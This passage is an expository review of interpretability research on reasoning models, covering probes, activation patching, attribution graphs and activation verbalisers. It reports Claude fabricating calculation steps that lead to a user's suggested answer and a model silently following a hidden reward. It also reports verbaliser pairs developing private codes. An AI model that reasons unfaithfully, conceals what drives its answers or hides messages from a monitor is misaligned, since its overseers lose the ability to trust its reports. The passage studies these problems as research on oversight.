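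Three successful counterexamples in 50 attempts were enough to reject a feature, although the search usually ended within two rounds, meaning at least three of ten attempts had worked. (The paper gives these round counts for 153 features rather than 248, without explaining the difference.) Gemini made the guesses, wrote the counterexamples and gave the verdicts, and it rejected every feature it assessed. Running the test on a feature that researchers already have good reason to think tracks meaning would help show whether any feature can pass.

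The choice of texts may also have kept features for finding errors or changing approach from becoming candidates, because the first 64 tokens of a trace mostly restate the problem and announce a plan. The study also used the SAE from Galichin and colleagues, but it chose its own candidates by Cohen's d and doesn't report testing the 46 features. Its results cast doubt on the names of those features but don't show that the names are wrong.

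The paper's abstract describes the changes from steering as minimal, and the main text adds that some were harmful. Steering one of the three features tested reduced accuracy on the GPQA science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers. The drop shows that steering disrupted the model, but it is weak evidence of whether the feature tracks reasoning.

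Ma and colleagues limit their conclusions to single features selected by contrasting two kinds of text. They accept that a feature could respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning, and that a model could spread reasoning over many features or represent it non-linearly. Within those limits, they make a strong case that a feature shouldn't be called a reasoning feature just because its activity differs between reasoning and other text. Their results don't show that models lack internal states for reasoning.

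### Comparing a probe with the words alone

Researchers can apply similar checks to technique notes with little extra work. Suppose a probe in the invented example identifies "work backwards" notes with 91% accuracy on new notes, well above the 68% for always answering "no". The researcher then trains a second classifier on word counts instead of activations, and it scores 90%, only four fewer correct answers than the probe out of 400 notes.

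A small advantage doesn't prove that the activations add almost nothing. The two classifiers could be right about different notes. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, deal with this by giving the probe both sources of information at once and subtracting what the words can do alone:

$$\text{gain} = \text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

$B$ stands for the word information, $h$ for the activation, and 0 for a row of zeros that replaces the activation. In tests on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, the probes were for parts of speech such as noun and verb. The ordinary comparison suggested that part-of-speech information faded in later layers. The conditional comparison showed that the part of this information not available from the word itself lasted much deeper into the model.

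If a classifier combining word counts and activations scored 94% on the notes, the activations would add four points to the 90% from word counts alone, even though the probe alone scored only 91%. But word counts ignore order, so the gain could still come from wording, such as the set phrase "last step first".

### Random labels

An accurate probe may also have learned a rule that has little to do with what the model represents. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this risk by giving each distinct word a random part-of-speech label that stays the same wherever the word appears. "Walk" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn such a *control task* only by memorising the words. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

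They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real labels, but the network could learn almost any rule based on words, so its success was weaker evidence about ELMo. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. The first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because a probe could identify the words more easily from the first layer.

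Control tasks are still used, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but they are a rough measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal solution to a control task is just to look up each word's label, and that such a task may not resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probe read a random model instead of a trained one, so accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe's ability to memorise.

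A researcher could randomly assign "yes" or "no" to each opening word and label each note by its first word. If the probe scored 88% on these labels, its 91% on the real ones would be unimpressive, and a simpler probe would be a better choice. Shuffling the labels among the notes checks the evaluation itself. It leaves no rule to learn, so accuracy on new notes should be no better than 68%. A higher score would point to a fault, such as trying every layer and reporting the one that did best on the test notes.

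Picking the best of 16,384 SAE features is also a way of fitting the labels. Repeating the search with shuffled labels shows how well the best feature can match labels by chance.

### Separating the words from the method

None of these checks changes the notes, so the researcher has all 400 rewritten without the typical words and has coders confirm that each paraphrase still fits its label. On the paraphrases, the probe's accuracy falls from 91% to 72%. Always answering "no" would score only four points lower, a difference of less than two standard errors.

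Overall accuracy doesn't show how badly the probe does on paraphrased "work backwards" notes. Suppose it recognised 110 of the 128 original "work backwards" notes (86%) but only 32 of their paraphrases (25%), and wrongly labelled 16 of the 272 other paraphrases (6%) as "work backwards".

The last check uses notes that contain the method's typical words but don't use the method, such as "Don't work backwards here; call the unknown x and write an equation." Suppose the probe gives a positive result for 70% of these notes. The four rates together show what the probe responds to.

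| | Note recommends the method | Note recommends something else |
|---|---|---|
| Typical words present | 86% | 70% |
| Typical words absent | 25% | 6% |

Adding the words raises the rate by 61 or 64 percentage points, while adding the method raises it by 16 or 19. The probe mainly detects the words and responds less to the method, or to something that goes with it, so it would be a mistake to use it as evidence for an internal state of "working backwards".

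The model might still have such a state. The first probe was trained on notes in which the words and the method nearly always appeared together, so it could predict the method from the words alone. The researcher can train a new probe on equal numbers of all four kinds of note, then test it on notes with phrases that weren't in the training data. If the new probe does well, the activations contain information about the method that doesn't depend on the usual vocabulary, and the first probe missed it. If the new probe also fails, the fourth claim has no support from that layer, though the information could be there in a form this kind of probe can't detect.

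## Tracing the computation that links the text to the answer

If the new probe succeeds, it will show that the activations at a note's tokens contain information about the method the note recommends. The model might still not use that information and might take its method from the problem statement instead. To find out whether it uses the information, researchers have to trace the computation from the note to the solution. They can copy activations from one run of the model into another, or map which parts of the model contributed to a particular token.

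### Copying activations from one run to another

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run into another to see which behaviour comes with them. For Mia's problem, the researcher needs two notes with the same number of tokens. Note A recommends undoing the operations in reverse order, and note B recommends writing an equation. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model with note A and record the solution, which starts from 11.
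2. Run it on the same problem with note B, and save the activations at the note's tokens after one layer, say layer 20.
3. Run it with note A again, but replace the activations at the note's tokens after layer 20 with the saved ones.
4. Let the model write its solution, and see whether it starts from 11 or writes an equation.

The choice of layer determines what the test can show. Attention reads the note's positions separately at every layer, so after a patch at layer 20, the first 20 layers still read note A and the later layers read note B. If the solution switches to an equation, the later layers are probably taking the method from the note's positions. A patch before the first layer would be the same as replacing note A with note B in the input, so it would add nothing to that simpler test.

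In a hypothetical test, a researcher takes 100 problems that the model solved backwards with a "work backwards" note, and patches in activations from notes about equations. As predicted, 35 of the solutions switch to an equation. Some could have switched because the patch disturbs the run or because the model picks its tokens partly at random, so the researcher repeats the test with activations from other "work backwards" notes. This time 28 solutions switch to an equation, so the category accounts for only 7 of the 35 percentage points.

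Even that 7-point difference is uncertain, because its standard error is 6.6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points, the researcher would need about 700 pairs of notes in each condition, or a paired design. In the earlier invented comparison, exchanging the whole text of the notes made a difference of 31 points. If the 7-point difference is real, it is a small part of those 31 points, so the model probably picks up most of the advice in its first 20 layers.

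This test concerns how the model uses a note. To study how the model came to write one, the researcher would patch the activations at the problem's tokens while the model writes and see whether the note changes.

### Patching features in two small models

Researchers can also patch individual SAE features instead of whole activations. Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (2026), did this with Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, models with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The models received school maths problems from a collection called GSM8K. One prompt put three worked examples before the question, and the other contained only the question. The researchers copied between 1 and 256 features from the first run into the second and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

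$$\Delta \log P = \log P_{\text{patched}}(\text{answer}) - \log P_{\text{baseline}}(\text{answer})$$

In the larger model, the copied features consistently raised the log-probability of the correct answer. With the larger of two sizes of SAE, copying just two features raised it by more than 3.2, which makes the answer about 25 times as probable if the logarithm is natural. The answer could still be very unlikely after such an increase, for example if it went from one chance in 10,000 to one in 400. In the smaller model, copying features did not reliably help and often lowered the probability.

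Chen and colleagues ranked the features by how much they differed between the two prompts. Yet in the larger model, features picked at random often helped more than the top-ranked ones. They conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. If so, a researcher who named the top few features and treated them as the mechanism would miss most of it. Alternatively, the swap itself may have been imperfect. Chen and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each kind of prompt, so the seventh feature in one SAE may be unrelated to the seventh in the other. Swapping features makes sense only if both runs go through the same SAE.

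The researchers present the results as evidence that written reasoning is more faithful in the larger model, meaning closer to how the model really reaches its answer. But they applied the patch in layer 2 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and they supplied the worked examples themselves. So the study shows that examples in the prompt put the larger model in a more helpful state, but it doesn't test whether any step the model wrote led to its answer. The features were also hard to name. When a language model described each feature and then predicted its activity from the description, the average score for the larger model with worked examples was 0.056, where 0 means the predictions were unrelated to the real activity.

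### Mapping the path to one token

Patching can locate information that matters, but it doesn't show the steps by which the model uses it. An *attribution graph* maps those steps for one prompt and one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these graphs.

The main obstacle is that a single unit in an MLP usually takes part in many unrelated computations. The researchers therefore train a *cross-layer transcoder*, which resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce what the MLPs compute rather than the activations themselves. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

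$$a_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x_\ell), \qquad \hat{m}_\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a_{\ell'}$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ holds the strengths of that layer's features, and $\hat{m}_\ell$ approximates the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a *replacement model*, which behaves roughly like the original but has parts that people can try to name.

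For a given prompt, the researchers add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, as unexplained "error nodes", and keep the attention weights from the original run. The replacement then gives exactly the original's output, and each feature's influence on another becomes a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

If source feature $s$ has a strength of 2 and its weight on target $t$ is 0.3, it contributes 0.6 to the target. Adding up all the contributions gives the target's value before the threshold. The full graph can have millions of links, so software removes the parts with little influence on the output. The smaller graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then name the remaining features, group similar ones by hand, and change them in the original model to check the result.

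### An addition, a suggested answer and a capital city

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successes, so these cases show what can happen inside a model but not how often it happens.

One prompt was 36 + 59. The graph has two parallel paths. One estimates the sum as "near 92". The other deals only with the last digits, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

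A coder would label that explanation "carrying", which would be wrong about how the model got 95, because the researchers found no carrying step on either path. The label would be partly right, since the model did combine 6 and 9 much as a person recalls an addition table. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition separately. Because the explanation came after the answer, it couldn't have helped produce it. If Claude had written out the carrying steps first, it could have used them when computing later tokens, and "carrying" might have been a fair description of that longer computation.

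The same 6-and-9 feature was also active on astronomical tables and academic references. One reference was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A sensible codebook would put a sum and a reference in different categories, even though the model uses part of the same mechanism for both.

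In another case, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. It can't calculate that cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Claude's written steps gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes 4 when multiplied by 5. In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's suggested 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5, through features for dividing 4 by 5. Suppressing those features in the original model moved its response away from 0.8.

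The written steps run forwards, from the cosine to the product, and a coder would probably label them "calculation". The model actually went from the suggested answer to the step that would justify it, so "works backwards" would have described the mechanism better, but nothing in the wording would lead a coder to choose that label. When the problem instead involved the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that the model did compute the root. The label "calculation" could therefore fit the text of both traces, even though the model performed the calculation it described in only one case.

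The researchers then varied the suggested answer. On the cosine problem, Claude's steps consistently led to whatever answer the user had suggested. On the square root, it always reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. This check doesn't use the model's internals, so anyone could repeat it on a closed model. The graph also showed the particular route, a division by 5, but not why the model attended to the suggestion. The researchers already had a good idea of what they would find.

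The third prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it could have identified the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Claude identified the state first, because a memorised link would not produce California's capital.

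Claude also used a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so "two-step reasoning" correctly describes one of two processes that ran side by side. Claude wrote no intermediate text here, so a researcher who sorted only written steps would have recorded no reasoning. If Claude had first written "find the state, then its capital", the note would have matched the two-step process, but a researcher couldn't have ruled out the direct path from the note alone.

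The study also found evidence of a plan that the text didn't mention. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote a rhyming second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and changing them there changed the word the second line was likely to end with. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Still, the result gives more reason than the earlier work on GPT-2 to think that a note could describe a plan already present in the activations.

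### Starting from patterns in the text

*How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* (2026) began with categories, as someone sorting technique notes would, whereas the cases above began with a prompt that the researchers expected to be interesting. The paper studies OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on a task based on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Both models solved about 95% of the problems when set to reason at length.

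The researchers identified six main patterns in the traces, including spotting analogies, systematic search and a more human-like strategic approach. In the strategic passages, they focused on self-verification, where the model checks its own work. They corrected some mistaken checks and corrupted some correct ones. Both kinds of change affected the accuracy of the final solution, which supports the claim that the model uses these checks to reach its answer on this task.

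They then looked for what produces the checks, using *causal mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular component. Both models have *mixture-of-experts* layers, in which each token passes through only a few of many small networks called experts. A small set of experts strongly affected verification, and combining their outputs was enough to make the models verify.

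This comes closer than most studies to showing both links, from the model's internals to a category of text and from the text to the answer. But the experts were linked only to verification, one behaviour within one of the six patterns, so the result doesn't establish separate mechanisms for analogy, search or strategy. Combining the experts' outputs could also prompt the model to start a check without doing the comparison that makes the check correct. The test with planted mistakes, proposed earlier for vectors that produce "wait", would distinguish starting a check from doing the comparison.

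### When the replacement differs from the original

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, and the original may work differently. In an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. The test left out tokens the original got wrong or predicted with high confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features failed to reproduce about 22% of the MLPs' output, by the researchers' measure of error.

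The corrections added for each prompt make the two models' outputs match, but the models may still reach those outputs through different steps. Ameisen and colleagues therefore made the same changes in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they differed more with each further layer. In another test, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. A single link is therefore reasonably trustworthy, but a label like "works backwards" describes a chain of links, and a long chain is much less trustworthy.

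The number of steps in a graph can also be misleading. On a prompt that paired Copenhagen with its country, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer had a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but it hides any back-and-forth between layers in the original model.

The best way to address these worries is to intervene in the original model, as the researchers did with Texas and California. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's output, because their method of intervening guarantees some of the predicted changes in earlier features. The tests are still coarse, since the researchers usually change whole groups of features at once and report the layer where the effect is largest. A successful test therefore supports the overall structure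 of a graph but doesn't confirm every link in it.

Interventions can't supply what the graph leaves out. For technique notes, the most serious omission is how the model computes its attention weights, which the method takes as given. When Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer to the letter beside 1945, but not to anything that explained how the model identified 1945 as correct. Similarly, a graph of a solution could show that information came from the note's tokens without showing why the model attended to the note instead of the problem statement.

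### Two mechanisms that pass the same test

Even perfect interventions on the original model can leave more than one explanation standing. Suppose a researcher has found the state that holds 22 in Mia's problem. Changing it to 24 makes the model answer 9, and changing it to 30 makes it answer 12. That fits a process that subtracts 6 and then halves. It fits a process that halves first and then subtracts 3 equally well, because for every value $y$

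$$\frac{y - 6}{2} = \frac{y}{2} - 3$$

The researcher could change this one state any number of times and still not be able to tell the two processes apart by their final answers. *Identifiability* is the question of whether the evidence singles out one explanation. Here the researcher can answer it by finding the next state. When this state is set to 24, one process computes 18 next and the other computes 12.

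The ambiguity matters only for some labels. "Starts from the final result" is true of both processes, but "undoes the steps in reverse order" is true only of the one that subtracts first. The intervention does rule out any process that never uses the 22.

*Causal abstraction* is a formal way to set up such tests. The researcher writes an algorithm with named variables, such as "the value before halving", and maps each variable to part of the model's activations. The algorithm is a good description if changing those activations has the same effect on the model as changing the variable has on the algorithm. The usual score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the share of interventions after which the model gives the output the algorithm predicts. The two processes above would get identical scores for the state that holds 22.

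The researcher also chooses the map. If it can be any function, however complicated, it can do the arithmetic itself, and the researcher may then "find" an algorithm that the model doesn't run. A complex probe has the same weakness. Researchers can reduce the risk by allowing only simple maps, testing several intermediate values, and including at least one rival algorithm that predicts something different. A high score for "works backwards" is little evidence for that category if "simplify the expression" would have scored as high on the same interventions.

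### When the test changes the computation

All of these methods assume that a model works in much the same way while someone interferes with it. In *Schrödinger’s CoT*, a Brown University study, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) argue that it may not. They had gpt-oss-20b add pairs of three-digit numbers, using 256 traces in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the trace adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. They changed one number, such as 511 to 611 where the trace adds 30, and checked whether the model wrote 641 or the original 541.

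Averaged over five steps, the model followed the change 39.3% of the time. At one of the last steps, where it only had to copy the final sum, it followed the change about half the time. These rates don't necessarily mean that the model often doesn't use its written steps, because it usually corrected the error when the researchers let it continue freely. Of 60 continuations they read, 73.3% explicitly corrected the error, 3.3% carried it through to a wrong answer, 10% added an unnecessary step that made it look deliberate, and 13.3% reached the correct answer without accounting for it. A model that judged all 3,072 continuations found corrections in 66.6%.

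The corrections are hard to interpret because the model might have checked the step and found the mistake, or it might already have had the right answer and written a correction that led to it. A coder would use the same label in both cases.

The researchers then tested whether their interference had made the model rely less on the step. Focusing on the step that adds the tens, they first patched in the changed number at different depths. Patches between layers 5 and 19 mostly led to the changed result, while patches at earlier or later layers mostly left the original result in place. They think the early layers detect the inconsistency, and that a patch in the middle layers comes too late for the model to adjust.

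In a further test of the same step, they fixed the attention weights using patterns recorded on 20 other problems.

| Attention weights | Runs that gave the changed result |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed, from runs with an altered step | 14.7% |
| Fixed, from undisturbed runs | 73.3% |

Fixing the weights can't explain the jump by itself, because fixing them to the patterns from altered runs produced no such increase. The model seems to use the written number in ordinary runs and disregard it when it looks wrong. A researcher who saw only the 21.1% would have concluded that the model mostly didn't use this step to reach its answer.

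The finding doesn't prove that the written step produced the answer in ordinary runs. The model may also compute the sum directly from the question. When both methods give the same number, the experiment can't show how much each contributes. Kang and colleagues conclude that the traces mix real computation with justification. They also tested simple addition, which the model may be able to do without writing anything. Their results for other steps were mostly weaker.

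They cite earlier work that raised similar concerns. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when researchers disabled one part of a model, other parts could take over its job, which makes the disabled part look unimportant. Makelov and colleagues found that a patch can also make an unimportant state look important by activating a normally unused pathway. In the invented patching test, the lower layers read one note and the upper layers read another, and a model might react to that clash. Notes of the same category clash less, so the control that uses them removes only part of the problem. The true effect of the category could therefore be larger or smaller than 7 points.

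Researchers can make such reactions less likely by keeping their changes close to what the model normally processes. A replacement note that the model wrote for the same problem is less likely to cause them than an edited note. In the blackmail study, resampled sentences likewise changed behaviour more reliably than handwritten ones. Combining methods with different side effects also helps. If exchanging the text, patching its activations and fixing attention all identify the same step, the result is less likely to be an artefact of one method.

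### The cost per prompt, and closed models

In the invented test, the model must write a complete solution in each patched run and in the run with note A. The run with note B can stop once the model has processed the note. This is practical for 100 pairs of notes. Finding which tokens and layers hold the information takes far more computation. For a 12-token note in a 40-layer model, patching each token at each layer takes 480 runs, or 48,000 for 100 pairs. Researchers can instead estimate the effects from gradients, which takes much less computation but is less exact.

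Attribution graphs require a transcoder, which takes a lot of resources to build but can be reused for many prompts. After that, the main requirement is people's time. Even after software has pruned it, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, and it explains the choice of only one token. Spending two hours on a graph for each of the 128 "work backwards" notes would take 256 hours. At the success rate that Lindsey and colleagues report, about 32 of those graphs would be satisfying.

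Combining those 32 graphs into a finding about the category would also be difficult. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", and no feature was active on all 12. If even prompts completed with the same word have no feature in common, notes about the same method are unlikely to share one, and the researcher has to decide by hand which features count as the same. A more realistic plan is to use text exchanges on all the notes, patching on perhaps a hundred, and graphs on a few where the exchange and patching results disagree.

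Outsiders can still test predictions about a closed model's process by changing its input. If the model works backward from a suggested answer to a value that it then multiplies by 5, suggesting 3 should make it write 0.6 as that value. If the service lets users supply the start of a trace, they can also change a written 22 to 24 and check whether the model then writes 18 and 9, though it may correct the change instead. These tests can support claims about the steps that run through the written text, but not about the computation inside each forward pass.

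The remaining option is to trace the computation in an open model that behaves similarly. Two models can produce the same output through different computations, so a mechanism found in the open model is only a hypothesis about the closed one. Outsiders can test that hypothesis only where it predicts a difference in what the closed model writes.

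## Using tools that describe activations in words

An attribution graph explains a single token and may take a researcher hours to read. Several newer tools take an activation and immediately produce a description in words. These tools could be useful to researchers who have already sorted a model's notes into categories, because they can apply the same codebook to the descriptions. For example, a coder could label a technique note "work backwards", then label a description of the model's activation just before it wrote the note. If the two labels agreed more often than the problem statement could explain, that would be evidence of an internal correlate, without the need to train a probe for every category.

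In most of these tools, though, a language model writes the second text, so its wording may reflect that model's habits rather than the activation.

### From an activation to text and back

An *activation verbaliser* is a model trained to turn another model's activations into sentences. Training one is difficult because nobody knows the right sentence for a given activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a second model, the reconstructor, whose task is to recover the activation from the verbaliser's description.

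Both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt with a placeholder token, and the software puts the activation where that token's embedding would normally go. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from, turns those passages back into a vector. Training minimises the average squared distance between this vector and the original:

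$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the description, $\hat{h}(z)$ is the reconstructor's vector and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. FVE, the fraction of variance explained, is 0 for a system that always guesses the average and 1 for perfect recovery. If the activations had an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and the reconstructions had an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

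This objective doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and described what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that the reconstructor could use, and penalised it for drifting too far from how it wrote after training on the summaries. The finished tools reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Each reads only one layer, about two thirds of the way up in the three main Claude versions, so it can miss anything that the model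 represents only in other layers.

The prompt for the summaries suggested ten kinds of feature, such as the genre of the text and the logical step that should come next, and it required the last item to deal with the final token. If a researcher sorted the descriptions and found that many mention an expected next step, that pattern could come from the prompt, just as the prompts for stored lessons can determine what those lessons are about. About 95% of the training text was ordinary documents rather than conversations with Claude, so the tool had relatively little practice with activations from a model working on a user's task.

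### Editing a rabbit into a mouse

The best evidence that the descriptions are related to the model's behaviour comes from changing them. Fraser-Taliente's team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of the couplet in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned the rhyme "rabbit". The descriptions at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

The researchers then rewrote one description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference as a steering vector:

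$$\Delta = \hat{h}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \hat{h}(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The second formula adds the direction to the activation at the line break, and $\alpha$ sets its strength relative to the activation's length. When the addition was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and the edit succeeded about half the time, with "mouse" or "house" as the new rhyme. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat".

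Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a vector built from a text full of references to mice might promote the word "mouse" in any context, so this result is only modest evidence that the original description had captured a plan. In a stricter version of the test, they replaced the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a tool trained on the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The failure on Opus may therefore be due to the layer rather than the description.

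Another experiment avoids the problem of promoted words. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, and steering by the difference made odd answers more common than steering by a random vector did. The edit contained no number for the model to repeat. The effect was fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered how often the unsteered model gave even numbers, and the set-up didn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service. The researchers take the result as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the model responds to the vector much as it would to a prompt announcing a penalty. On this reading, the state affects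 the choice but could be a representation of the instructions rather than a belief.

### Identifying a state and explaining its role

Šekrst and Geld's main objection is about which descriptions can get a high reconstruction score. They divide a description into clauses that identify an activation and clauses that characterise what it does. Suppose the activation just before a model writes its note on Mia's problem were described as "Arithmetic puzzle that gives the final result; the model is preparing to undo the steps." The first clause may be nearly enough to reconstruct the activation. Changing the second to "the model is preparing to write an equation" would change the score only by as much as the new words moved the reconstructed vector. If they moved it very little, a false clause would score about as well as a true one.

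This is a serious problem for technique categories, because a coder who labels the description "work backwards" is relying entirely on the second clause.

Fraser-Taliente's team tested whether reconstruction favours the truth by deleting single claims from descriptions. Losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one, although the trend was too noisy to be much use for judging individual claims. Šekrst and Geld point out that every claim in the test was about the input text, not what the model was doing. They also note that false claims close to the topic mattered more than unrelated ones. This would be expected if the reconstructor responds to how near the words are to the right region, and true claims about a text are the nearest on average.

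One proposed check is to edit only the clause that characterises the model's state, then run the original and edited descriptions through the tool's own reconstructor. If the vector doesn't change, the score is not evidence for that clause. If it does change, researchers can use the difference between the two vectors to steer the model and see from its behaviour whether the state plays the role the clause assigned to it.

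### How little of a description has to be true

Experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, show how inaccurate a description can be while still allowing the activation to be reconstructed. Using Anthropic's published code, researchers trained one verbaliser from normal summaries and another from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many claims in the trained verbalisers' descriptions fitted the text.

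| Starting summaries | Claims that fitted, before reinforcement learning | Claims that fitted, after | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| Deliberately false | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The verbaliser that began with false summaries reached almost the same score as the normal one, although nearly everything it wrote about the text was wrong. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word correctly. A third version, trained only on the closing paragraph about that word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The normal verbaliser became less truthful as its reconstructions improved.

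These were small-scale runs on an older model. Anthropic's tool for Opus 4.6 did much better: 64% of its claims about themes were correct, as were 28% of those naming an entity and 24% of those giving a detail. In another run with the Qwen verbalisers, every summary at first ended with the sentence that Carthage must be destroyed, but reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. A fixed sentence takes up space without helping the reconstructor, whereas a false claim that varies with the text can still be useful, so training is less likely to remove it.

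Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, checked claims one at a time on a verbaliser that others had already released for the same Qwen model. He changed each specific claim in a description to a false alternative and measured how much the reconstruction suffered. His score sets chance level by comparing reconstructions with the wrong activations:

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{h}, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}, \qquad \Delta\tilde{r}(c) = \tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c})$$

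The floor is the average cosine similarity between reconstructions and mismatched activations, and $z_{\neg c}$ is the description with claim $c$ reversed. Complete descriptions scored 0.84, but reversing a specific claim made a difference of more than 0.05 for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims tested.

That 2% is a lower bound, because the test isn't sensitive. In one control where a topic was known to be present, the test detected it only 28% of the time. The reconstruction score held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when he masked the content words, so it did depend on the gist of the text. Probes suggested that many of the specific facts were hardly present in the activation. Such a score can support a claim like "arithmetic puzzle", but it is much less clear whether it could support "undo the steps in reverse order".

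Dingeto also trained verbalisers on artificial stories whose contents he knew exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, a worse problem than unsupported detail because the reconstruction depended on false claims. In an invented example, the verbaliser might write "red" whenever an object is blue, and the reconstructor might learn to decode "red" as blue. When he used a separately trained reconstructor, which had not learned the code, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their effect.

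Anthropic's researchers looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, so a code in the exact phrasing or order is unlikely. This doesn't rule out a code in which "red" means blue, because the French "rouge" could also mean blue. Testing with a separate reconstructor is therefore a useful additional check before taking a description literally.

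Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study with small added predictors that keep chosen facts readable in its activations. After this training, an independent probe of Pythia-160M distinguished true claims about those facts from false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. This could help a developer who decides in advance what should stay readable, but it can't show what an existing model was computing when it wrote 400 notes.

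### Reading for themes and confirming them

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, describes practical ways to handle many of these problems. The researchers read descriptions for themes rather than single claims, and try to confirm findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. They also give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because recurring claims about the text were true more often.

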